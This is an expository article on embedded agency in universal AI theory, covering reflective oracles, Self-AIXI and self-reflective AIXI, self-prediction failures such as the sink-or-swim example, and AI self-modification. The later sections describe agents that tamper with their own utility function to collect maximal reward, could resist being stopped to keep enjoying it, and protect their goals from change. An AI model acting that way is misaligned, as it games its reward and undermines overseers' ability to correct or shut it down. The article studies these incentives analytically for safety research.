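No program can calculate the forecasts of a predictor that can learn every sequence a program produces. If some program could, another program could calculate each forecast and output the bit that was forecast as less likely. The predictor would then never give the actual next bit a probability above ½, so it would fail to learn that program's sequence.

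Solomonoff's predictor avoids the contradiction because it lies outside the class of programs it considers. Its forecasts are only limit-computable: a program can produce guesses that converge to them, but cannot determine when a guess is close. AIXI uses these forecasts, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains AIXI or a later self that reasons like it. AIXI may therefore never learn to predict such an environment.

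An ordinary oracle, one with definite answers, does not help. Kusum notes that if every program has such an oracle, the best predictor for those programs is again too powerful to be one of them. Programs with a stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but predicting this larger class of programs requires a still more powerful one.

Some small classes contain their own best agents. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. Each believes the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone else defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect from round 50 may do best by defecting from round 49, which is another rule of the same kind. Kalai and Lehrer said beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to what the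 other players actually do. This is difficult to achieve with a class that also includes every computable rule.

### Putting predictor and predicted in one class

*Reflective Solomonoff induction* replaces ordinary programs with machines that share one reflective oracle. With this oracle, the predictor can use bisection to find a complete set of probabilities for every machine, even one that might never halt.

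The weighted average over all these machines is itself within reach of a machine with the same oracle. More precisely, there is a predictor ξ in the class such that, for every finite sequence *x*,

> ξ(*x*) ≥ the sum, over all hypotheses ν in the class, of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(*x*)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of ν's shortest description. The sum can fall short of a full set of probabilities because the weights may add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns what is left over, which is why the formula has an inequality.

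Since ξ belongs to the class, so does any machine that uses ξ's forecasts. The contrary program can now query the oracle about whether ξ gives the next bit more than a ½ chance of being 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Because this program is one of ξ's hypotheses, the errors in ξ's forecasts must shrink to zero with probability 1. Any forecast other than exactly ½ would be wrong by more than ½, so ξ must eventually forecast exactly ½ every time, and the oracle's random answers must make the program's output close to a fair coin flip.

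For the similar case of two agents playing Matching Pennies, Wyeth and colleagues explain how a weighted average over infinitely many machines can equal ½ exactly. Many of the machines in the average never halt, and the oracle determines how their probabilities are completed. This gives it enough influence to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

An agent can now learn about its later self as it learns about anything else. Suppose it has only two hypotheses. The first is that it runs a safety check with probability 0.9 each day, and the second is that it does so with probability 0.5. The second starts with 100 times the weight of the first. If the agent runs the check on ten consecutive days, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, which raises its probability to about 78%.

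### Learning a rule that covers only part of a sequence

The usual convergence theorems assume that a machine in the class produces the whole sequence. But an agent's successor may follow a simple rule even if the world around it follows none. Kusum studied a version of this problem for sequences of bits. In the simplest case, every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything.

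Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane used the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits, and produced a sequence in which the probability the predictor gives to the correct even bit falls well short of 1 infinitely often. They also showed that the predictor learns all computable rules of this kind if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

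Kusum's proof that ξ learns the rule compares it with a hypothesis ν that copies ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and uses the rule for the even ones. Because ν is a simple modification of ξ, it belongs to the same class. Suppose its weight is 2⁻²⁰:

1. ξ gives every finite sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that ν gives it.
2. The two agree on the odd bits, and ν gives each even bit a probability of 1.
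3. So if we multiply together the probabilities that ξ gives to the even bits, the product never falls below 2⁻²⁰.

ξ can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times, and its forecasts must approach 1. This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because ν would have to copy forecasts that lie outside the ordinary class.

If the odd bits record what a successor observes and the even bits record what it does, ξ will learn any computable rule the successor uses to choose its actions, no matter how strange its surroundings are.

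Kusum also allows rules that only set limits, such as "after a warning light, the probability of a 1 is between 0.9 and 1". Let *d*ₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast at step *t* and the permitted range, and let K be the number of bits needed to describe the limits. For any process that respects the limits,

> 2 × the expected value of (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the squared distances add up to at most about 35 on average. The forecast can then miss the range by more than 0.1 about 3,500 times at most, however long the sequence. With probability 1, the distance tends to zero.

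If the two limits are equal, the rule gives an exact probability. Lattimore and his co-authors had asked whether their rescaled predictor could learn such rules. Kusum proves that ξ can, but the question about the ordinary predictor remains open. The theorem also extends to forecasts about the next *m* bits.

Another result is about *calibration*, which means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Suppose ξ keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7. Kusum shows that if we give less weight to forecasts near the ends of that range, the proportion of 1s on those occasions ends up as close as we like to the range. This holds for every sequence, even one that no machine in the class could produce.

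Finally, Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every hypothesis in the class. After the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, it replaces ξ's forecast with ⅓ + *p*/3, where *p* is a probability taken from one of the other hypotheses. If *p* is 0.6, the forecast is about 0.533, and multiplying it by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers *p*. No sequence can begin with more than one of these histories, so the change affects at most one forecast along any sequence, and the new predictor gives every sequence at least a third of its former probability. It is unknown whether ξ's own forecasts already contain enough information to recover every hypothesis.

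### Three agents and their later choices

In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define *reflective AIXI*, an agent that is uncertain about its environment, which may contain other agents with the same oracle, but takes its own policy as known. Wyeth says that the construction implicitly relies on the following principle: if an agent always predicts its later choices correctly and takes the best action given those predictions, its choices are also the best long-term plan.

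Suppose an agent can go left or right today. Tomorrow it will choose between rewards of 3 and 8 if it went left, or between 5 and 6 if it went right. An agent that knows it will choose the larger reward values left at 8 and right at 6, so it goes left, as it would if it had planned both days in advance. The same reasoning covers any finite number of days. If later rewards count for less, so that the total weight is finite, the days beyond some point make almost no difference.

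In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that predicts its own later choices. Planning by search takes a lot of computation, and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero reduce the amount by training a network to imitate the results of their own searches. *Self-AIXI* replaces the search altogether. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about its own policy. It looks for the best action only at the current step and uses its beliefs about its policy to predict all its later actions. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

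In the example above, suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it will choose the larger reward with probability 0.4 after going left and 0.5 after going right. Going left is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and going right is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, so it goes right.

Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* has a single belief ξ about the whole history of actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, had already raised the possibility of treating the agent's actions as random in this way. After a history *h*, self-reflective AIXI chooses

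> π(*h*) ∈ argmaxₐ E_ξ[γₜ*r*ₜ + γₜ₊₁*r*ₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂*r*ₜ₊₂ + … | *h*, *a*]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, γₜ is its weight, E_ξ is the expected value according to ξ, and argmaxₐ is the set of actions *a* with the highest value. The agent chooses only the current action, and ξ gives the probabilities of everything after it, including the agent's own later actions.

| Agent | What it is uncertain about | How far ahead it chooses | Where its later actions come from |
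|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | the environment | all future steps, in effect | its own policy, which it takes as known |
| Self-AIXI | the environment and its own policy, separately | one step | its beliefs about its policy |
| Self-reflective AIXI | the environment and its own actions, together | one step | its joint belief ξ |

### Learning that one's actions go wrong

An agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones has an advantage when it may lose control of those later actions. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can notice that it usually misbehaves there and stay out.

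Self-reflective AIXI does not correct for every kind of interference. If a fault always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the action it wants but gets the other one. Wyeth considers this acceptable because a decision theory should state which action the agent wants if it is in control. *Hardened AIXI*, an earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, handles such swaps by working out from the history which actions it really took.

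A joint belief also lets an agent learn about the world from its own choices, which is useful when the world contains copies of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that finds itself cooperating has evidence that its copy will cooperate too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that beliefs weighted by simplicity always include some such link between an agent's choices and the rest of the world. For example, if an agent's program takes 500 bits to describe, a description of a world with two copies has to include those 500 bits once, whereas describing two unrelated agents of the same size takes about 1,000 bits.

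Wyeth also asks what would happen if such an agent read its own source code. It might become almost certain of its next action and then have to evaluate alternatives it considered nearly impossible. It would never divide by zero, because ξ gives every finite history a positive probability, but Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave as those probabilities became very small.

### An agent inside its own policy class

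Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Their argument assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is one of the policies it considers, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues gave no example in which this is true. The assumption is hard to satisfy because, here as elsewhere, an agent that uses an ideal predictor of some class of policies tends to fall outside that class.

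Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with reflective oracles. Let ζ be the agent's overall belief about its own policy, covering every policy that a machine with the oracle can follow, and let ψ be its overall belief about the environment. The agent evaluates an action by using ψ to predict percepts and ζ to predict its own later actions, and it can calculate the action's value to any desired accuracy. It can then choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question about a test machine, as in the previous section.

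Self-AIXI is therefore a machine with a reflective oracle, so its policy is one of those that ζ covers. ζ gets the policy's probabilities from the oracle, so it never has to run the policy. This avoids a circular computation, since the policy itself depends on ζ.

Their first theorem of this kind requires that an ordinary program can calculate the overall belief about the environment to any accuracy. This excludes the most natural choice, the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate this way, because no program can list them all. In a second theorem, the environments use the same oracle as the policies. This requires an oracle that distinguishes actions from percepts and treats an output of the wrong kind as a failure to halt.

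The assumption of a shared oracle is also easier to justify in the second theorem than in games. Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify for separate players, but they find it sensible for a single agent to use the same oracle to model itself and its environment. The real environment need not use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

They also found a mistake in Catt and colleagues' formula for the value of an action. Suppose an agent can start a two-day job. Starting gives a reward of −4, and finishing gives −4 + 10 = 6. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be persistent (starting and finishing every job) or lazy (doing neither). If it treats the decision to start as evidence about itself, it concludes that it is persistent and values starting at −4 + 6 = 2. The published formula leaves out this update and values starting at −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so the agent would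 rather do nothing.

With the update, Self-AIXI follows *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they would indicate about the outcome. Self-AIXI would be closer to causal decision theory without the update. Wyeth and colleagues think the omission was probably unintended, since it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

### Joint and separate beliefs

Self-AIXI has two separate beliefs, ζ, which it updates only on its actions, and ψ, which it updates only on its percepts. Self-reflective AIXI updates a single belief ξ on both. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, separating the beliefs makes surprisingly little difference. Let ψζ(*h*) be the probability that the two separate beliefs together assign to a history *h*.

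1. A machine with the oracle can alternate between ζ for actions and ψ for percepts. This combination is one of ξ's hypotheses, so ξ(*h*) ≥ *c* × ψζ(*h*) for some constant *c* above 0.
2. We can also use ξ just to predict the next percept from the history and the latest action. This defines an environment that ψ covers with some weight *w*, so ψ gives the percepts at least *w* times the probability that ξ does.
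3. Likewise, we can use ξ just to predict the next action. This defines a policy that ζ covers with some weight *v*, so ζ gives the actions at least *v* times the probability that ξ does.
4. Multiplying ξ's probabilities for the percepts by its probabilities for the actions gives ξ(*h*). So ψζ(*h*) ≥ *w* × *v* × ξ(*h*).

The two probabilities therefore agree up to a constant factor, however long the history. Suppose *w* and *v* are both 2⁻¹⁵, so that ξ(*h*) is never more than 2³⁰ times ψζ(*h*). If ξ gave each day's events a probability of 0.9 and the separate beliefs gave them 0.8, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.125 a day and pass 2³⁰ after 177 days, so the gap cannot last that long.

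Wyeth describes the difference as a bias in the agent's starting beliefs. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. But a constant factor can be large enough to affect many early decisions.

The argument relies on the oracle in steps 2 and 3, which split ξ into two parts that both still belong to the class. Nobody has proved a similar result for ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter proved a related negative result. If we apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together, its predictions of the percepts can be worse than AIXI's by more than any constant factor.

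### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle makes arbitrary choices when it completes the probabilities of machines that never halt, and some of ξ's forecasts depend on those choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces an oracle that has no such choices to make. It answers questions about a single predictor ρ, such as whether ρ gives the next bit more than a 0.7 chance of being 1 after a certain history. The predictor ρ, called a *reflective universal inductor*, is a weighted average over machines that can consult the same oracle.

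The predictor ρ leaves out any probability that a machine never halts, so its forecasts may add up to less than 1. The paper suggests interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist.

The proof that such an oracle exists requires each machine to set a limit, before each output bit and without consulting the oracle, on the number of questions it will ask. This limit makes exact planning impossible. An agent that compares two actions by bisection might need infinitely many questions if they are equally good, and it cannot compare them by asking about a test machine, because the oracle answers questions only about ρ. The agents in the paper therefore look a limited number of steps ahead and accept a small error, though over time they can look further ahead and reduce it.

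All agents that use this oracle must also start with the same weights, whereas a reflective oracle supports agents with different weights. But ρ is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor, and the self-reference is easier to see because ρ makes predictions about agents that use ρ. It is not known whether a given set of weights determines a unique ρ.

The arbitrary part of a reflective oracle's answers does little harm to prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the same accuracy guarantees hold for both predictors, as long as the machine producing the actual history does not get stuck.

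### Convergence along the actual history

Let μ be the actual process that produces the agent's actions and percepts, combining its policy with its environment. If μ belongs to the class of hypotheses, then with probability 1 the following holds:

> As the actual history grows, the greatest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event tends to zero.

The events can concern the whole infinite future, as in "I will run the safety check every day from now on". The result still holds if the agent later learns, breaks down or runs a completely different program, as long as one machine with the oracle can describe the entire process, including these changes.

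The agent cannot tell when its forecasts have become accurate, but their overall error is limited. If the shortest description of μ takes 1,000 bits, ξ always gives the actual history at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that μ gives it. For example, if μ is certain of each event, ξ can give the event that happens a probability of ½ or less at most 1,000 times.

This guarantee covers only predictions made after histories that occur. If the agent never takes an action, ξ and μ may agree that the action is very unlikely and still disagree completely about what would follow it. Wyeth's robot can avoid this problem if the radiation always gives every action at least some fixed chance. Every action then keeps occurring, and the robot's estimate of each action's value converges to the correct one.

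## Why accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good plans

An agent that chooses only its next action compares its options by predicting what it would do after each one. To plan well, it therefore needs these predictions to be correct even for actions it never takes, and it cannot check those predictions against its actual history.

### When an agent should not assume control

One reason to predict later actions instead of planning them is *action corruption*, in which something changes an agent's action after the agent chooses it but before it takes effect. Wyeth's cleaning robot suffers from this when radiation flips bits in its memory. Suppose cleaning an irradiated room is worth 1 if the robot behaves properly and 0 otherwise, while cleaning the corridor is worth 0.6. In irradiated rooms, the robot behaves properly only 30% of the time. A robot that plans its whole sequence of actions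 values the room at 1, goes in every time, and gets 0.3 on average. A robot that has learned to predict its own behaviour in such rooms values them at 0.3 and cleans the corridor instead.

The robot is a simpler version of an example from Soares. An agent can win ten prizes instead of one by cracking open a box, which takes a long computation, but a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle this because it does not model its decisions as computed by hardware. Wyeth thinks the example is weak, since an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn from experience that some of them produce heat. He is more troubled by the case where heat makes the agent take actions it did not intend, which AIXI would not learn to expect.

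Wyeth also distinguishes "noisy" situations, in which another action occasionally replaces the one the agent selects, from "out-of-control" situations, in which its selection has no effect. An agent that predicts the results correctly in a noisy situation selects the best action given the noise. When it is out of control, every selection is equally good.

### Sink or swim

The caution that protects the robot can also be a mistake. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink.

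Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent were in the water, it would choose to swim, so the best plan is to jump in and swim across. But suppose the agent gives itself only a 0.4 chance of swimming after the jump. It then values jumping at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for staying, so it stays.

The swimmer never finds out that it was wrong. Each day it predicts that it will stay, and it does, so its self-predictions are always correct. Only jumping would produce the evidence to correct its estimate of 0.4. The robot makes the same calculation, but its low opinion of itself comes from earlier visits to irradiated rooms, whereas the swimmer's comes from its starting beliefs.

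AIXI can get stuck in a similar way if it suspects there are sharks in the sea. The same can happen to any agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and thinks some mistakes may be permanent. Wyeth finds sink or swim more jarring because the agent could have been certain of swimming if its designers had made it plan both steps together.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents whose hypotheses include the truth approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. Staying on the island fits this definition because it is the best response for an agent that believes the 0.4 figure. Nothing the agent observes while it stays will change that belief.

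### A theorem about self-trust

In 2025, Wyeth claimed that an agent with enough confidence in itself avoids this trap. His theorem concerns self-reflective AIXI and its joint belief ξ. As before, μ is the actual process that produces the agent's actions and percepts. Suppose that the environment involves no chance and that total reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem states that for every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that if

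> ξ(*h*) ≥ (1 − δ) × μ(*h*) for every finite history *h*

then the agent's expected reward is within ε of the best possible. In other words, an agent that is nearly certain of its own policy is nearly optimal.

In the proof, Wyeth splits ξ into the true process, with weight 1 − δ, and a remainder with weight δ. Because rewards cannot be negative, the remainder should lower the agent's estimate of an action's value by at most δ. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so Wyeth replaces the value of each later step with the value of the best action at that step. He repeats this until the remaining rewards are negligible, and gets the value of the optimal plan minus small errors.

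Wyeth later added a note to the post saying that the theorem is broken, and he doubts that it is true as stated. The agent's estimates can be too low for off-policy actions, the ones it never takes. It may therefore pass over the best action, which makes the replacement invalid.

A further part of the theorem, on whether the agent stays confident as it learns, required that two actions never be equally good. The agent breaks ties at random, so a correct hypothesis about its policy gives each of two tied actions a probability of ½. If a rival hypothesis happens to predict the chosen action with certainty every time, its weight relative to the correct hypothesis doubles at each tie, growing by a factor of about 1,000 after ten ties.

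### Supposing an action that one never takes

Sink or swim can illustrate Wyeth's note. Suppose the agent knows all about the sea and has two hypotheses about itself:

- With weight 1 − *d*, it follows its true policy, which never jumps but would swim if it were in the water.
- With weight *d*, it follows a rival policy, which jumps and then swims with probability 0.4.

The theorem's condition holds with δ = *d*. To work out what jumping is worth, the agent supposes that it jumps and updates its beliefs:

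> P(true policy | jump) = (1 − *d*) × 0 / ((1 − *d*) × 0 + *d* × 1) = 0

Only the rival remains, so jumping appears to be worth 0.4, whether *d* is a tenth or a billionth. The agent therefore stays, as its true policy prescribes, and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. Since the loss is the same for every *d* above 0, no amount of confidence short of certainty brings the agent within, say, 0.1 of the best plan. The proof fails because the true policy has a weight of 1 − *d* before the agent supposes that it jumps, and 0 afterwards.

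More experience does not help. Suppose that under the rival hypothesis the agent jumps with probability ½ each day instead of immediately, and that the rival's weight *d* starts at 0.01. After ten days on the island, that weight has fallen to about one in 100,000. But the rival is still the only hypothesis under which the agent jumps, so jumping appears to be worth 0.4, as before.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes these agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. When an agent supposes that it takes an action, it rules out every universe in which it does something else. It then picks the action whose remaining universes are the most rewarding. The swimmer does not actually jump, so when it supposes that it does, it rules out the universe it really lives in, along with the only accurate account of what it would do in the water.

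Complete certainty does not guarantee good plans either. If *d* is 0, the agent's beliefs match the true process exactly, but that process never includes a jump. As Kusum notes, one can choose any forecasts after a history of probability zero without changing the process, so a perfect match is compatible with any forecast about what follows a jump.

### The off-policy assumption behind Self-AIXI

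Catt and colleagues needed an extra assumption to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. They call it "reasonable off-policy", or "sensible off-policy" in one version of their paper.

Let the agent's *shortfall* after a history be the best value it could achieve from there, minus the value it expects given its predictions of itself. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. On average over the agent's histories, from some time on, the assumption requires that

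> largest shortfall after any next action ≤ (1 + α) × shortfall after the agent's own next action

for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, then 1/γ is about 1.11, so no alternative may leave the agent with a shortfall more than about 11% larger than its own choice does.

As Self-AIXI learns to predict itself, the value it expects comes within some small amount β of the value it estimates for its best next action. Its shortfall today is then at most β plus γ(1 + α) times its shortfall tomorrow. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, γ(1 + α) is 0.945. Applying the same bound to every later day limits today's shortfall to β / (1 − 0.945), or about 18β, which tends to zero as β does.

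Sink or swim violates the assumption. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every day, and a life of staying is worth 0.5. Its shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after staying and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after jumping, which is 20% larger. The discount widens the gap further.

Wyeth calls the assumption inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion. For the swimmer, it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped, that it would swim. The assumption is weaker than the conclusion, because an agent with equally large shortfalls everywhere would satisfy it. But learning already handles the actions the agent takes, and the assumption covers the untested ones, which are harder.

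Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except with some exotic classes of hypotheses, but the sink-or-swim example is not exotic. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and point out that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Some experimental evidence suggests that self-prediction can work well. Catt and colleagues compared a computable approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in two. Any errors it made about untested actions evidently did not make it perform worse than the AIXI approximation, but five environments are too few to support a general claim.

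### Planning the whole sequence

The swimmer avoids its problem if it plans the jump and the swim together, as AIXI would. The plan is then worth 1, and the agent never uses the 0.4 chance that it will swim. But an agent that plans this way also assumes it will have control in the irradiated rooms, so the robot goes back to planning to behave properly. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs between the two approaches.

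A compromise is the *k-step planner* in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which plans its next *k* actions and predicts the ones after. A two-step planner solves sink or swim as described. But suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of making each one. An agent that plans only the jump expects to reach the other island with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and stays. If it plans the jump and three strokes, the probability rises to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is still too low. If it plans four strokes, the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the agent jumps. But a robot that plans equally far ahead will assume that it can behave properly for its first four actions in an irradiated room.

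Planning ahead also raises the question of whether an agent should treat its planned actions as evidence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent that plans its whole sequence of actions but predicts each percept only from the actions up to that point. They call this arguably short-sighted, because the agent ignores any evidence its intended later actions might provide.

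Taking its own future actions into account can mislead a robot. Suppose that half the rooms are irradiated, and that the robot always behaves properly in a clean room but only 10% of the time in an irradiated one. If it assumes that it will behave properly in the next room, its estimate of the probability that the room is irradiated falls from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so merely planning to behave properly makes the room look safe.

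### Forced exploration

A designer could instead make the agent occasionally pick at random from all its actions. The agent would then gather evidence about the water, and supposing that it jumps would no longer rule out its true policy.

If *d* = 0.01 in the earlier calculation and the true policy jumps by chance with probability *e*, then after supposing a jump, the agent gives its true policy a weight of 0.99*e* / (0.99*e* + 0.01). Jumping is worth 0.4 plus 0.6 times this weight. Once *e* is above about 0.2%, that value exceeds 0.5 and the agent jumps deliberately. Radiation that gives every action a fixed chance of occurring has the same effect, which Wyeth calls "smuggling in a free exploration rate".

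Some random actions are fatal. If an agent has a 0.2% chance each day of taking an action that destroys it, its chance of surviving 1,000 days is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents meeting certain stronger standards of long-run optimality die with certainty, and they chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI. An agent could act randomly less often over time, but if the rate falls quickly enough to give it a chance of surviving forever, it will make only finitely many random trials of each action, which may be too few to learn from.

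*Thompson sampling* explores more selectively. The agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues show that agents with a reflective oracle can explore this way if they can calculate their initial weights and the weights add up to exactly 1. Several such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium even if they start without knowing the game's rules.

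The swimmer would jump under this method if it drew an accurate hypothesis about the sea, and would then swim because it follows a plan. But an agent that thought the water was 95% likely to be lethal would still jump on about 5% of its draws. An agent that follows a plan between draws is also back to assuming that it controls its later actions.

Exploring doesn't help an agent that must learn from another agent's history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) studies AIQI, an agent that learns the values of actions without a model of its environment and explores at a fixed rate. AIQI can fail when it has to learn from the records of an earlier policy that it did not control. Whatever its exploration rate, there are cases in which some policy can learn from these records to act optimally in every environment under consideration, but AIQI does not get close to optimal in at least one of them.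 An earlier theorem of Hutter's shows that AIXI does learn to act optimally in such cases. A successor that inherits its predecessor's records may be in AIQI's position.

### Choosing a better oracle

Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which select the consistent answer that is best for the agents, might repair his theorem. The swimmer's true policy never jumps because jumping appears to be worth 0.4, and that estimate in turn depends on the policy never jumping. Another answer may be equally consistent, and a cooperative oracle could select it if it were better for the swimmer.

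Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to its own policy, whatever that turns out to be, and 0.01 to the rival. It would always swim if it were in the water. Three answers are then consistent:

| Agent's actual chance of jumping | Its forecast of swimming if it jumps | Apparent value of jumping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | stay |
| about 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.994 | jump |

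A cooperative oracle would select the answer in which the agent jumps. The agent would not need to take random actions and could keep predicting its later choices, so the robot could still learn to avoid irradiated rooms.

This works only if the agent initially gives its own policy enough weight. With a weight of 0.1, jumping would be worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and staying would be the only consistent choice. A suitable oracle is also not guaranteed to exist in general for an agent whose unlimited future depends on an endless chain of later selves. Even if one exists, the same program with the same weights would stay on the island if its oracle predicted that it would never jump.

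## Whether an agent with ideal foresight would rewrite itself

The swimmer stays on the island because it misjudges what it would do in the water. An agent with ideal foresight would not make this mistake, because it would know how every possible successor behaves, even after actions it never takes. Whether such an agent would rewrite itself depends on how it values the future it foresees.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would protect their own goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument and described two ways of valuing the future under which the argument fails.

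### Actions that choose the next policy

In this model, every action has two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its present policy never modifies itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because an agent that improves with practice can be following one fixed rule for responding to its whole history.

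The agent chooses from a list of policy names, such as all computer programs, because it cannot choose from all policies. A policy assigns an action to every history, and each action includes a choice of policy. If the agent could choose any policy, there would have to be more policies than there are. The best policy may therefore lack a name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for it.

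In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which its successor tries to maximise. This gives the agent just as much control over later behaviour. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise, so the agent can make its successor follow that policy by choosing this function.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any of these changes at any time and knows what each would do. They also assume that the environment and the utility functions respond only to the agent's outward actions, so nothing rewards or punishes the agent just for rewriting itself.

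### Three ways of valuing the future

Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. The agents differ in how they calculate the total:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, whatever policy it installs.
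- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts later actions from the policy that will actually be in charge.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

> E[*u* + γ × V(π′)]

where *u* is the utility of the next step according to the present utility function, π′ is the policy that the action installs, and V(π′) is the value of letting π′ act from then on. The ignorant agent puts its present policy in place of π′. The hedonistic agent replaces *u* with the utility function that the action installs.

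Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that changes its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1. Suppose a day of good chess is worth 0.8 under the original utility function and a day of careless chess is worth 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all the days add up to 10. The agent plays well today either way, but after the command it would have no reason to look for good moves, so suppose it would play carelessly from tomorrow.

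| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | new | present | 8 | 10 | types the command |
| Ignorant | present | present | 8 | 8 | either |
| Realistic | present | new | 8 | 1.7 | leaves itself alone |

The realistic agent counts 0.8 for today and 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 for the careless days that follow. The total, 1.7, is the command's actual value by the original standard, whichever agent types it.

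A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest total by making every outcome worth 1, no matter what it does in the world. At worst, it would care only about surviving to enjoy this, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which try to collect as much reward as possible, can have this kind of incentive.

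An ignorant agent does not want to change itself, but it may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Agents designed as if they were separate from their environment, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense. Knowing about its own hardware would not help such an agent if it still calculated values as though it would always follow its present policy.

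### Why a realistic agent's successors act well

Suppose that a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy π₁. Everitt and colleagues prove that after every history that actually arises, the policy then in charge chooses an action at least as good as the one π₁ would choose, by the original utility function. The proof works forward from the first step:

1. At the start, π₁ is in charge, and it acts optimally by assumption.
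2. Suppose that the policy in charge at some step acts optimally but installs a successor that would make a mistake after some percept.
3. It could have taken the same outward action and installed π₁. After every percept, π₁ would do at least as well as that successor, and after this one it would do better.
4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing π₁ has a higher expected value. Installing the other successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts step 2.

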